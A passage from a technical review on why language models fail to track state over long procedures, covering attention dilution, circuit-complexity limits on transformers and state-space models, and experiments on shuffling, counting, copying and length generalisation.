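Dilution could still contribute, because state tracking needs many successful lookups where a recall question needs only one. If longer input lowered the reliability of each lookup from 99.9% to 99%, recall would hardly change, but the chance of getting 100 lookups right would fall from 90% to 37%. Longer inputs in the cup task also add steps. If each swap takes an illustrative 13 tokens, an input of 128,000 tokens contains about 10,000 swaps, of which about 100 concern the table in question. An input of 8,000 tokens would contain at most six swaps for that table. LEAPS therefore shows that poor recall alone can't explain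 the decline, but not how much comes from less reliable lookups and how much from the extra steps.

In another task, Yen and colleagues changed the operations while keeping the length fixed. In the original version, most steps add a coin to a pile or take one away, and 10% swap two piles. Raising the share of swaps to 90% cut scores on short inputs by as much as half. Dilution doesn't obviously explain this drop, since there was no more text to search. Swaps do change which pile the model has to follow, so a mistake is more likely to spread. By 128,000 tokens, scores on the two versions had converged at about 60%, which is worse than repeating the starting counts would score.

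### The Stroop test

In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (PNAS Nexus), Patel, Wang and Fan (2026) gave models the Stroop test, a classic psychology task. The models saw images of colour words printed in a different colour, such as "RED" in blue, and were asked to name the colour of the print. According to the news release on EurekAlert!, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on five words to 57% on ten and 15% on 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words, then fell to 24% at 40. Newer models, including GPT-5, gave similar results.

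The researchers inferred a problem with attention from the models' answers. The study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports accuracy under different conditions but no attention weights.

The comparison conditions suggest that list length alone was not the problem. Models still did very well on long lists when the words matched their colours, and they were nearly perfect at naming the colours of rows of Xs (Dolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*). If the number of items alone had weakened attention, models should have struggled with these lists too. The researchers blame the lack of a mechanism for suppressing a habitual response, in this case reading the word. This resembles Gong's finding that competing content did more harm than poorly aimed attention.

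### Varying length and steps separately

To tell dilution apart from the effect of more steps, an experiment has to vary the amount of irrelevant text and the number of steps independently. Most tests have done only one or the other:

| Test | Steps needed | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, padded problems | Fixed | Varied |
| Hong and colleagues, hidden sentences | One lookup | Varied |
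| Latent List | Fixed | Varied |
| Raju and Netrapalli, Tower of Hanoi | Varied | None added |
| Yen and colleagues, cup swapping | More in longer inputs | More in longer inputs |

Latent List, a task Hong and colleagues describe, comes close to an explicit procedure. The model carries out a fixed number of operations on a Python list while the researchers vary the filler around them. Filler made of operations that cancel each other out lowered accuracy more than print statements did, which leave the list unchanged. The model may have lost track of the list's state as it kept changing, or the cancelling operations may have been harder to distinguish from the ones that mattered.

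None of the explicit-algorithm tests described so far varies the number of steps and the length of the input independently. This would be easy to do with a running total. Each prompt could contain 10 or 100 additions and be padded to 5,000 or 50,000 tokens, with every step scored. Some prompts could be padded with blank space, and others with additions to a second, clearly labelled total that the model is told to ignore. Those extra additions would give the model similar items that compete for attention, without adding steps to the procedure. If the model writes out its working, the 10-step runs would also need filler in place of the missing subtotals, because otherwise the 100-step runs would still have the longer context.

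## The view that the architecture cannot carry a state: the "illusion of state"

If models fail because slips accumulate or long inputs weaken attention, better training could still solve the problem. A more pessimistic view is that no amount of training could, because a network with a fixed number of layers can't keep updating a state indefinitely. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved a theorem of this kind in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. The theorem applies to models that answer without writing out intermediate steps, and it doesn't rule out the bracket-matching task, so it can't explain the failures that people now describe as an "illusion of state".

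### Why the state looked real

A state-space model reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, h, which it updates at each token:

h(i) = A(i) h(i−1) + B(i) x(i)

Here x(i) is the current token, the matrix A(i) determines how much of the old state carries over, and the matrix B(i) determines what the new token adds. This update looks like a recurrent network's, and some researchers had suggested that state-space models could track state as well as recurrent networks do. Merrill and colleagues showed that two common designs, S4 and Mamba, cannot. These models carry numbers from one token to the next, but their updates are too simple for some kinds of state tracking.

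Their main example is a shuffling problem. Five items start in the order ABCDE, and the input lists a series of rearrangements. If the first swaps positions 1 and 3, the second swaps 3 and 5, and the third swaps 2 and 4, the order becomes CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA. The model must give the final order.

Five items have only 120 possible arrangements, so 7 bits are enough to record the current one, compared with 25 bits for the stack in the bracket test. The shuffling problem is harder because the result depends on the sequence of the shuffles, whereas a model can add up a list of numbers in any order. With three items, two running counts still solve the problem, one tracking whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even and the other counting the rotations modulo 3. The problem also breaks down into simple counts with four items, but not with five.

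### The argument, step by step

Theorists work out what a network with a fixed number of layers can compute by comparing it with circuits made of simple gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. A circuit for longer inputs may have more gates per layer, within limits, but not more layers. The gates in each layer all work at once, and a gate can, for example, check whether at least k of its inputs are on.

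The class NC1 contains TC0 and allows circuits whose number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The shuffling problem with five items is among the hardest in NC1, because a simple translation turns any other NC1 problem into it. If TC0 circuits could solve it at every length, the two classes would be the same. Researchers widely believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

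Merrill and colleagues then show that S4 and Mamba stay within TC0. They substitute each update into the next, which for three tokens gives

h(3) = A(3)A(2)B(1)x(1) + A(3)B(2)x(2) + B(3)x(3)

The state is now a sum of products, and a circuit can compute all the terms at once instead of computing each state from the one before. In S4, the matrix A is the same for every token, so the products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A varies with the token but has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, so multiplying the matrices means multiplying ordinary numbers. A fixed number of circuit layers can do either calculation and then add up the terms, assuming the bits used to store each number grow only with the logarithm of the input length.

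A circuit with a fixed number of layers can still compute a stack of a fixed number of these model layers. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can solve the shuffling problem at every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal had proved the corresponding limit for transformers in 2023, so the limit also applies to the architecture behind most chatbots. But both results concern models with a fixed number of layers that don't write out intermediate steps. They rule out perfect accuracy on inputs of unlimited length, and don't predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

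The same limit applies to some familiar tasks, such as tracking a chessboard. Merrill and colleagues translate the shuffling problem into chess, where 12 legal moves can swap two pieces and leave the rest of the board unchanged. Tracking the board is therefore just as hard as tracking the shuffle if the notation gives only the squares each piece moves from and to. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

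A single recurrent layer can solve the shuffling problem if A can be any matrix that depends on the current token, so recurrence itself doesn't prevent a model from tracking state. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a linear recurrent network can track rearrangements of n items with a state of n − 1 numbers, or four numbers for five items.

### The experiments behind the phrase

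Merrill and colleagues also trained small networks on three problems with 60 possible states each. The first used the 60 rearrangements of five items that take an even number of swaps, which are as hard to track as the full set of rearrangements. The second combined rearrangements of four items with counting modulo 5, and the third was addition modulo 60. The networks had to give the running result after every step in a sequence. For each sequence length, the researchers recorded how many layers a network needed to get more than 90% of sequences entirely right.

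An ordinary recurrent network and a state-space model with less restricted matrices solved all three problems with one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on both shuffling problems. The results on the five-item problem fit the theorem well.

The theorem doesn't explain why the networks failed on the four-item problem, because that problem is in TC0 and the theorem doesn't rule out solving it. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these networks may be unable to express everything in TC0, or that they could express a solution but training doesn't find it.

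### Trained transformers use parallel shortcuts

A transformer can also track a long series of shuffles without going through them one at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on a million sequences of 100 shuffles, some with three items and some with five. The models predicted the order after every shuffle without seeing their earlier predictions.

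The researchers looked for signs of a step-by-step simulation inside the networks and found none. Most of the evidence pointed to a method that groups the rearrangements. For a series of eight, it works like this:

| Stage | What the network combines | Rearrangements covered by each result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neighbouring rearrangements | 2 |
| 2 | Neighbouring pairs | 4 |
| 3 | Neighbouring groups of four | 8 |

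This works because grouping the rearrangements differently doesn't change the result, as long as they stay in the same order. Some models first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible final orders, and then grouped the rearrangements to find the right one among the rest.

Li and colleagues used linear probes to read the current order from the network's internal values, and found that deeper layers contained it for much longer sequences. They also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original internal values for part of the sequence to see when the original answer came back. Both results matched the grouping method, although the researchers note that other methods might produce the same patterns.

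Grouping lets a fixed number of layers handle many rearrangements. If each layer doubled the number covered, seven layers would cover 128 and 20 layers would cover more than a million. A real network might need several layers for each doubling, but the numbers would still be far larger than in most tests of prompted models. The architectural limit applies to inputs of unlimited length, but it poorly explains why a large model fails on 50 or 100 steps.

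The trained models did much worse than this calculation allows. Their accuracy was perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, then dropped steeply. Models that used the odd-or-even shortcut generally failed at shorter lengths than the others. Which method a model learned could depend only on the order of its training data, so the architecture alone didn't determine how it tracked state.

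These were small models trained on the shuffling task, with no algorithm in the prompt. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) reports that model size made little difference, which suggests that larger models would behave similarly. The researchers had not yet tested models without this extra training. If prompted models also use such shortcuts, giving them a left-to-right algorithm won't necessarily make them compute the answer from left to right.

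### Written steps lift the limit

A model that writes down the order after every rearrangement doesn't have to process the whole sequence in one run. In the example above, it could read CDEBA from its own working, apply the next swap, and write the new order. Each update applies one rearrangement to one of 120 orders, so a longer sequence requires more runs but doesn't make each update harder.

The 2023 proof about intermediate tokens, described in the first section, covers this case because the shuffling problem can be stated as a regular language. More generally, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) notes that a transformer can simulate any computation if it can write enough intermediate tokens.

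These results require enough output tokens to record the steps, and they don't guarantee that a trained model will carry out those steps correctly. Still, they mean the theorem can't explain a failure by a model that has room to write out its state. Such a model might copy the order incorrectly, lose its place or stop early, but none of these failures follows from its fixed number of layers.

### Does the theorem explain the bracket failures?

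The bracket test limits nesting to five levels, so a fixed number of layers is enough to solve it. In that respect it is much easier than the shuffling problem. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that two layers are enough for a state-space model, even with a fixed number of bits per number.

The first layer computes how deeply nested each bracket is. The second tracks the most recent bracket at each level. The model then finds the top of the stack at the deepest level whose most recent bracket is an opening one. In the string `([]{`, the most recent brackets are `(` at level one and `{` at level two, so the top is `{`. If the next character is `}`, the most recent bracket at level two is a closing one, so the top is now `(`.

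Transformers can do the same. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) shows how to construct transformers that handle brackets with limited nesting, and Takashiro and colleagues cite an earlier proof that attention networks of fixed depth can handle the language used in their test. They conclude that expressive power "does not appear to be the binding constraint". They think the transformers they trained failed because training on short examples didn't produce a rule that worked on long strings.

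The case is even stronger for the frontier models than for the small networks. The same proofs apply to the frontier models' task, and these models could also generate reasoning tokens before answering. The theorem therefore can't explain why their accuracy fell.

The theorem doesn't rule out perfect single-run answers on several other tasks from earlier sections either:

| Task | Ruled out for unlimited inputs, if TC0 and NC1 differ? |
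|---|---|
| Keeping a running total | No |
| Matching brackets up to five levels deep | No |
| Following a machine with four states | No |
| Tracking balls as five cups change places | Yes |
| Multiplying a chain of 2 × 2 matrices | Yes |

Even in the last two rows, the theorem explains little of what researchers observed. Sinha and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably multiply two matrices without writing out their working, but the theorem is about chains of unlimited length, so it doesn't explain failure on a chain of two. For the cup task, the illustrative figures in the last section give about 100 relevant swaps in an input of 128,000 tokens, and seven rounds of grouping could cover those swaps.

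A "no" in the table doesn't mean a transformer can learn the task. TC0 is only an upper limit, so a task in TC0 is not guaranteed to be possible. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do, and none accounted for their successes and failures on its own. A theory can also predict a failure correctly for the wrong reason. Several theories predict that transformers will struggle to decide whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, and they do. But the networks couldn't even fit their training examples, which suggests that training failed to find a solution, whether or not one existed.

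### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make a different argument for an architectural limit, about models that do write out their steps. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, they argue that a model's attention becomes less able to recover the state as its written reasoning grows. On their main task, accuracy fell below 50% at 19 to 31 steps, depending on the model.

In that task, the model gets a starting order and a target order for 8, 12 or 16 items, and must turn the first into the second by swapping adjacent items. The researchers measured difficulty by the smallest number of swaps needed, from 1 to 60, but accepted any list of swaps that reached the target. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3 and DeepSeek R1.

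#### The capacity argument

Guo and colleagues first estimate how much information one attention layer can retrieve. Their upper limit, in bits, is proportional to

H × log₂(L) × √d

where H is the number of attention heads, L is the context length and d is the size of each head. The formula assumes that the vectors attention retrieves are nearly uncorrelated, that different heads contribute roughly independent information, and that the number of distinguishable directions in a head grows with the square root of its size. The square root is a modelling assumption, not something the researchers derive.

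Guo and colleagues put the limit at about 18,400 bits, using figures they treat as a rough guide for GPT-4o. Recording the order of 16 items takes about 44 bits, so the estimated limit is roughly 400 times what the task requires. They therefore say that total capacity is not the constraint, and suggest instead that retrieval gets less reliable at each successive step. They leave a rigorous link between this idea and the capacity formula as an open problem.

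They model the decline with an error rate that rises in a straight line. For GPT-4o, the fitted rate starts at 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The chance of making no errors in d steps is then at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

This reaches 50% at about 22 steps, compared with about 35 without the second term. The model fits the data better than a constant error rate does, but it is still the accumulation view with a rising error rate, and it doesn't explain why the rate rises.

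The researchers suggest changes in attention as a possible cause. In five openly available models, attention became more spread out as the reasoning continued, and accuracy tended to be lower when attention was more spread out (correlations between −0.68 and −0.74). But spread and accuracy both change with the number of steps, so they would be somewhat correlated even if neither affected the other. The researchers estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their model requires. They attribute the rest to falling attention on the tokens that record the state, which they did not measure separately.

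#### Tools and extra training

Models solved 17–42% of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps with written reasoning, and 76–94% with a solver. Telling the models the minimum number of swaps raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, and encouraging them to reason for longer raised it by about one point or less.

The gap between tool use and written reasoning doesn't isolate state tracking. The solver found the complete solution, so the model only had to call it and report the answer. Without the solver, the model had to find a solution as well as keep track of the order. It could have done this with a simple rule, by repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that were in the wrong order relative to the target. But the prompt did not include that rule, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could follow an explicit algorithm.

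Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of minimum length. This is how its accuracy changed:

| Minimum number of swaps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 11–20 | 61.2% | 64.9% |
| 21–30 | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| 31–40 | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| More than 40 | 6.4% | 6.6% |

Across all puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the training added only 0.9 points. The researchers take this as evidence of an architectural ceiling. They reason that the training should have added at least five points if the problem were only the model's reasoning strategy, but they set that threshold themselves.

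#### Is there an architectural ceiling?

The fine-tuning result shows that this amount of training on worked solutions doesn't fix the problem in this model. The cause may be a limit of the architecture, but a small model and a modest set of examples could produce the same result. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and datasets are needed to distinguish these explanations. They also didn't test a recurrent network or state-space model, the natural comparison for a claim about transformers.

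Some of their other results are less consistent with a ceiling. The 50% point rose from 19 or 20 steps in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 28 in models with 70 or 72 billion. The researchers fit this rise to the width of the network, but a formula based on the number of parameters fits at least as well. o3-mini also reached 31 steps, compared with 29 for the larger o3, which the researchers attribute to the way o3-mini reasons. A limit that changes with size and reasoning strategy isn't a fixed property of transformers, though it may still be partly architectural.

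Harder steps could also explain part of the accelerating decline. Puzzles that needed more swaps generally had more items, so the model had to write out and update a longer list. In a separate task, the model followed a machine with 4, 8 or 16 states, and the researchers varied the number of steps without changing the amount of state. GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 50% at 21 steps, close to its result on the main task. This suggests that longer lists weren't the only problem, but it doesn't show that the architecture is the cause.

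Visible output also had a limit of 8,192 tokens. The researchers found that few of the failed answers they sampled had been cut off, but they didn't record how often this happened overall.

Results from other tests make it implausible that attention in transformers generally loses track of the state after 20 or 30 written steps. The Tower of Hanoi curves from Raju and Netrapalli imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro could complete about 130 moves half the time when the prompt gave it a rule for each move. GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers at 80% accuracy in the running-total test. These tasks have different steps, and addition is easier to rearrange than a series of swaps, but neither result should have been possible under such a general limit.

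### State that the model never writes down

The shuffling theorem concerns states that a model computes from its input. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models had a related ability, which they call latent state persistence. A model with this ability can choose something, hold it without stating it, and use it later.

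In one test, the researchers told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether it was thinking of a particular number. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, each time in a separate conversation. If a model chooses one number each time and answers honestly, its rates of answering "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1, even if it has a favourite number.

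Seven of the models never answered "yes" in 2,000 trials, so their total was zero. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.205, so reasoning tokens didn't reliably solve the problem. Three models came close to 1, but this doesn't prove that they had chosen a number. One of them, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. When models did say "yes", they strongly favoured the number seven.

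Huang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a basic difference between transformers and human working memory. The architecture makes such a memory difficult, because a number that the model never writes down doesn't pass to the next run as a separate piece of information. But it doesn't force inconsistent answers. A model that always worked out "seven" from the same opening instruction would score exactly 1, and training could in principle produce that behaviour without changing the architecture.

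A prompt that gives the algorithm usually avoids this problem, because the starting state is in the text and the model can write down each later state. The results matter more when an interface removes earlier reasoning or the instructions discourage the model from recording the state.

In a second test, models had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, and GPT-4o mini in all of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is maintaining a hidden choice.

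Their follow-up weakens that conclusion. When they named the object with every question, GPT-4o finished 21% of games without a contradiction, compared with 13.5% before. When they also supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and other properties, it finished 27.5%. It no longer had to remember a hidden object or know any facts, but it still failed in nearly three-quarters of the games. If every wrong answer led to a contradiction, an error about once in 190 questions would produce that result.

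## The view that models have learned only familiar lengths and formats

On this view, models fail on long procedures because training never required them to learn a version that works at every length. They learned one that works only for the short lengths and common formats they saw in training. The architecture may still be able to represent the general version, and the later steps need not be harder than the earlier ones.

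Research on length generalisation is older than today's chatbots. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) among the early studies. Across those studies, whether transformers coped with longer inputs depended on how the network encoded position, how the researchers laid out the data, and other training settings.

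*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applies this view to written reasoning. Models trained under controlled conditions did well on familiar problems but got much worse when the task, length or format changed, and using larger models helped little. State-of-the-art models showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that whether written reasoning works depends on how closely the problem matches the training data. That is easier to establish for the controlled models than for commercial ones, whose training data are mostly unpublished.

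### What a network can express and what it learns

Even when some setting of a transformer's weights solves a task, training on short examples may not find it. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) try to predict when training will find such a setting for regular languages, which take only a fixed amount of memory to recognize.

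Their theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting earlier symbols and comparing the counts. Earlier work proved that, under idealised training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task that C-RASP can express. Experiments suggested that they fail on tasks it can't express. One such task is flip-flop, which requires recalling the last bit written and would be trivial for a person. Yang and colleagues give a procedure that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language.

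They tested the theory by training small GPT-2 networks on 125 languages. The networks read strings of up to 50 symbols and predicted the machine's state after each one. On strings of up to 500 symbols, they stayed almost perfectly accurate on languages within C-RASP, while accuracy on the others usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols. Two very similar languages could differ in whether they were within C-RASP. For example, networks behaved quite differently on strings made by repeating `ab` and `bbaa` in any order than on strings made from `ab` and `aabb`.

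Bracket matching with limited nesting is one of the favourable cases, because counts can replace the stack. For each type of bracket at each level, the network can subtract the number closed from the number opened to find how many are still open.

Even so, the plain transformer that Takashiro and colleagues trained on short bracket strings did badly on longer ones. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues tested their networks under favorable conditions. They removed the position encoding, chose the network's size partly by its accuracy on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language, and plotted the best successful run. The theory therefore predicts what a transformer can learn under such conditions, which may be more than it usually learns.

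### Counting identical symbols

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), Dai and Fan gave models strings such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items each contained. The prompt did not state a procedure, but adding one for each item is an obvious one.

The test adjusted the length of its strings to the performance of each of 126 model variants. It began with 16 strings, with lengths within 20% of a central length of 32 items. A model passed if its average error was below 5% of the central length, so it could pass without being exactly right. After a pass, the next strings were longer. Once the model failed, the test narrowed the gap between the longest length it had passed and the shortest it had failed. Every model reached a limit far below the length of its context window.

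A revised and retitled version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, uses a stricter test. Dai and Fan gave 205 models one string at each length, starting at one item, and accepted only exact answers. They define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it is usually wrong. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

At the limit, accuracy typically dropped from above 80% to below 20% while the length increased by only about a tenth of the model's capacity. For the same drop, the length would have to grow about sevenfold with a constant error rate per item, or by a factor of 2.7 with Raju and Netrapalli's threshold formula at q = 2. So neither formula, in those forms, fits the counting results.

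Beyond the limit, models often gave round numbers. In the first version, 500 was the most common wrong answer, and the model shown in detail also jumped to 1,000 and 2,000. The revised version also found answers that were off by a fixed round amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit, but it still got the last digit right throughout the tested range.

#### Symbols, separators and reasoning

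One frontier model could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). A general method of counting would work equally well with any separator, so this supports the idea that models learn to count in particular formats.

Changing the format can greatly change one model's score, but it rarely makes a model that counts poorly count well. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of symbol and separator. Differences between models explained 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), while differences between formats explained 6%. Among six open models with similar capacities, differences between formats explained 30%.

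In 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Some models did change a lot, in both directions. Among the six open models, reasoning raised capacity by 64% in one and 113% in another. It lowered capacity by 40% in a third, which recounted the items in groups until it ran out of tokens.

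### Do models run out of internal states?

In the first version, Dai and Fan compared the models to people counting on their fingers. They proposed that a model has a limited set of internal states that stand for numbers and starts guessing once it has used them all. Their main evidence came from Gemma 3 27B, an open model. It first went wrong at 27 items and soon began to answer 60, and later 100.

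They found a direction in the model's internal values that closely tracked the count. The tracking failed at about the same point as the model's answers. They then used activation patching, which replaces some of the internal values in one run with values from another. The original prompt had 10 items, and the replacement values came from prompts with 1 to 26. Replacing the values at the item positions changed the answer most in the middle layers, around layer 31 of 62. Replacing only the values at the last token of the prompt changed the answer only from about layer 51 onward. The model therefore seems to build up the count across the items and later move it to the last token, where it begins its answer.

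This is good evidence that Gemma has an internal count, but not that the count has a fixed number of places. In 40 trials on strings that were too long, the researchers moved the internal values to where the correct count should have been, but this did not reliably restore the right answer. The model evidently needs more than those values to answer correctly.

The revised version gives further reason to doubt that the models simply run out of states. In six open models, a measurement from an early layer kept rising with the true count past the limit, though less steeply, while a measurement from the last layer began to fall. Some information about the count survived without reaching the answer, although no layer still held the exact number.

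Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found an even clearer gap between the internal count and the answer in five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Linear probes could recover the correct count almost perfectly, even in layers where the wrong answer was forming. A late block in the network then overwrote the count with a fixed wrong answer. The block did this for repeated words separated by spaces but not for repeated digits, so this failure depended on the format.

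#### Mistakes on very short lists

Some models miscount lists that are far too short to use up any plausible supply of states. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to count lists of 3 to 15 items. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of 10 items correctly but only 5% of lists of 11. When the correct count was odd, it tended to answer with a nearby even number. Llama 3.1 70B usually counted too low, and OLMo 2 32B gave a few mid-range numbers too often.

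When the models were wrong, a probe could still recover the true count 85–96% of the time. The untuned versions of two Qwen models already did better on even numbers than on odd ones, and instruction tuning widened the gap. These mistakes seem to come from biases learned in training, although 11 items is not an unfamiliar length for a list.

A probe can read a count from a model even if the model doesn't use that count to answer. When Dai and Fan altered the readable count at the last token, the answers stayed the same. Altering it across the item positions in the middle layers changed the answers, but only in three of the six models.

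#### The request for a single integer

The prompt may have limited the models. It asked for one integer with "no words, punctuation, or explanation", so a model without reasoning tokens had to count the whole string without writing anything down. Its measured limit may apply only to counting this way.

Dai and Fan tested whether the models failed because they had trouble writing the number. They asked for the answer in words, as separate digits, or as the last digit alone, and the limits did not consistently rise or fall. But none of these formats let the models show their working. They also report that no prompt they tried raised capacity, but they had tried little besides adding neutral text and turning reasoning on. An obvious next test would be to ask for a numbered copy of the items.

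They argue that notes can't help because the items are identical, so a model that writes "50 so far" has no way to find item 51. It could number each item as it copied it, but then it would have to stop copying at the right place. When the researchers asked two models only to copy the string, both began making errors after a few hundred items. The models may therefore miscount partly because they lose their place in the string.

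### Copying long strings

Wen and colleagues studied copying in five commercial models in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One task was to reproduce strings made up of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. The other was to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated numbers into a Python list. An answer counted as correct only if every item matched. Accuracy fell on longer inputs for all five, often to well below 50%.

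That decline alone is weak evidence of what the models have learned, because a constant error rate of one symbol in a thousand would leave only 2% of 4,000-symbol strings correct.

To test the effect of repetition, the researchers built strings of exactly 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols, then changed some symbols at random. All three models tested were less accurate when more of the repeated blocks stayed intact. The amount to read and write was the same every time, so length can't explain the difference.

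#### Copying by position or by context

A model could copy by position, working out that it has reached the 500th symbol and looking up the 500th symbol of the original. It could instead copy by context, searching the original for the symbols it has just written and reproducing whatever comes next. Copying by context usually works on ordinary text but fails on repeated passages. In the string 01100111, for example, 011 appears twice, followed first by 0 and then by 1, so those three symbols alone don't determine which symbol should come next.

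Wen and colleagues prove that a single transformer layer with the usual position encodings cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols. Two layers can copy every string up to a length that depends on how large the weights may be. Frontier models have far more than two layers, so the researchers suspect that training steers them away from copying by position.

The researchers found signs of both methods in a small network trained on strings of up to 100 symbols. Some of its attention went to the markers around the string, which helped it find its place, and some went to places with matching context. The first pattern broke down on strings longer than those in training. The researchers could not inspect the commercial models this way, so they infer their mechanism from the effects of length and repetition.

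#### What copying adds

Copying requires no calculation, because every correct output is already in the prompt. The only state to track is the model's place in the string, which its own output shows. A copying failure therefore can't come from bad arithmetic or from not knowing the method.

This makes it more credible that models made errors on the bracket test because they lost their place in the strings, which were also long and repetitive. The comparison is imperfect because Wen and colleagues turned reasoning off for two of their models and set it to low for Gemini.

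The results also fit the view that long inputs weaken attention, since each repeated block adds another passage that the model can mistake for the right place. The two explanations complement each other, because training may lead a model to search for matching text, and competition between similar passages may then cause the search to go wrong.

### Changing the training

If models fail because of what they have learned, changing how they learn should extend the lengths they can handle. Wen and colleagues tried this for copying by giving each token a row and a column number instead of a single position. When the copy starts on a new line, each symbol is then in the same column as its original, or a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is.

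They pretrained networks with each scheme on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The largest networks, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored as follows on strings in which one symbol was much commoner than the other:

| String length | Standard positions | Rows and columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% |
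| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% |

The standard network had learned to copy at the lengths it was trained on, but not much beyond them. Fine-tuning also did not fix the problem in Qwen3-8B, which uses standard positions. Familiarity with the task is evidently not enough if the network's design makes a shortcut easier to learn than the general rule.

#### Progress-Aligned Recurrence

*PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called Progress-Aligned Recurrence on the shuffling problem from the "illusion of state" theorem. In this version the five items sit in boxes, and each move either swaps two of them or does nothing.

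The researchers modified Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model, to run its middle eight layers once for each move. Because a longer problem gets more passes through the layers, the theorem about fixed depth doesn't apply. (The fast-slow model trained on brackets also reuses its layers.) They trained the first pass to give the arrangement after one move, the second after two, and so on. They also rescaled the internal values after each pass to stop them from growing or shrinking.

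After training on problems of at most 32 moves, the model got all five boxes right in 95.5% of problems with 512 moves, 16 times the longest training length, averaged over six training runs. The same base model, fine-tuned to write out the full arrangement after every move, got 0.8%, the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements.

That comparison model was 100% accurate at 32 moves, the length it was trained on, but only 35.6% accurate at 64 and 3.1% at 128. A constant error rate per move can't explain this drop. Even if the model's true accuracy at 32 moves had been only 99%, its accuracy at 64 would have been about 98%. The moves were no harder in longer problems, and the model could write down the state after each one. The most natural explanation is that it had learned to carry out the written procedure only for lists of familiar length.

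PAR changes both the network and its training, so the gap between 95.5% and 0.8% doesn't isolate either. A further experiment comes closer. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the looped network on up to 16 moves, then asked about one box after 256 moves, where guessing would score 20%:

| What each pass learned to predict | Internal values rescaled? | Accuracy in each run |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer, on every pass | Yes | 21%, 21% |
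| The final answer, on the last pass only | Yes | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| The state after that many moves | No | 20% |
| The state after that many moves | Yes | 100%, 100%, 99% |

With rescaling, the network extrapolated reliably only if its training rewarded the right intermediate states. The layers were the same in each case, so this is direct evidence that a network able to express a solution won't necessarily learn it. The third row shows that the right training target was not enough either.

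What a model learned on short problems could also keep it from solving longer ones. In a related shuffling task, the method extrapolated to 16 times the training length when it started from the ordinary pretrained model. It reached only about 1.4 times when it started from a network that already solved short problems in one pass, because that network kept its old solution.

The method was less dependable in larger Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The best run at each size was perfect at 256 moves, but the averages ranged from 58% to 81%. The method also helped little with finding whether two points in a network are connected, a task with no fixed sequence of intermediate states. These experiments, on fairly small models trained for particular tasks, show that training can determine whether a model stays accurate on longer inputs, but not that this is why frontier models fail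 when a prompt gives them an algorithm.

### Making the view testable

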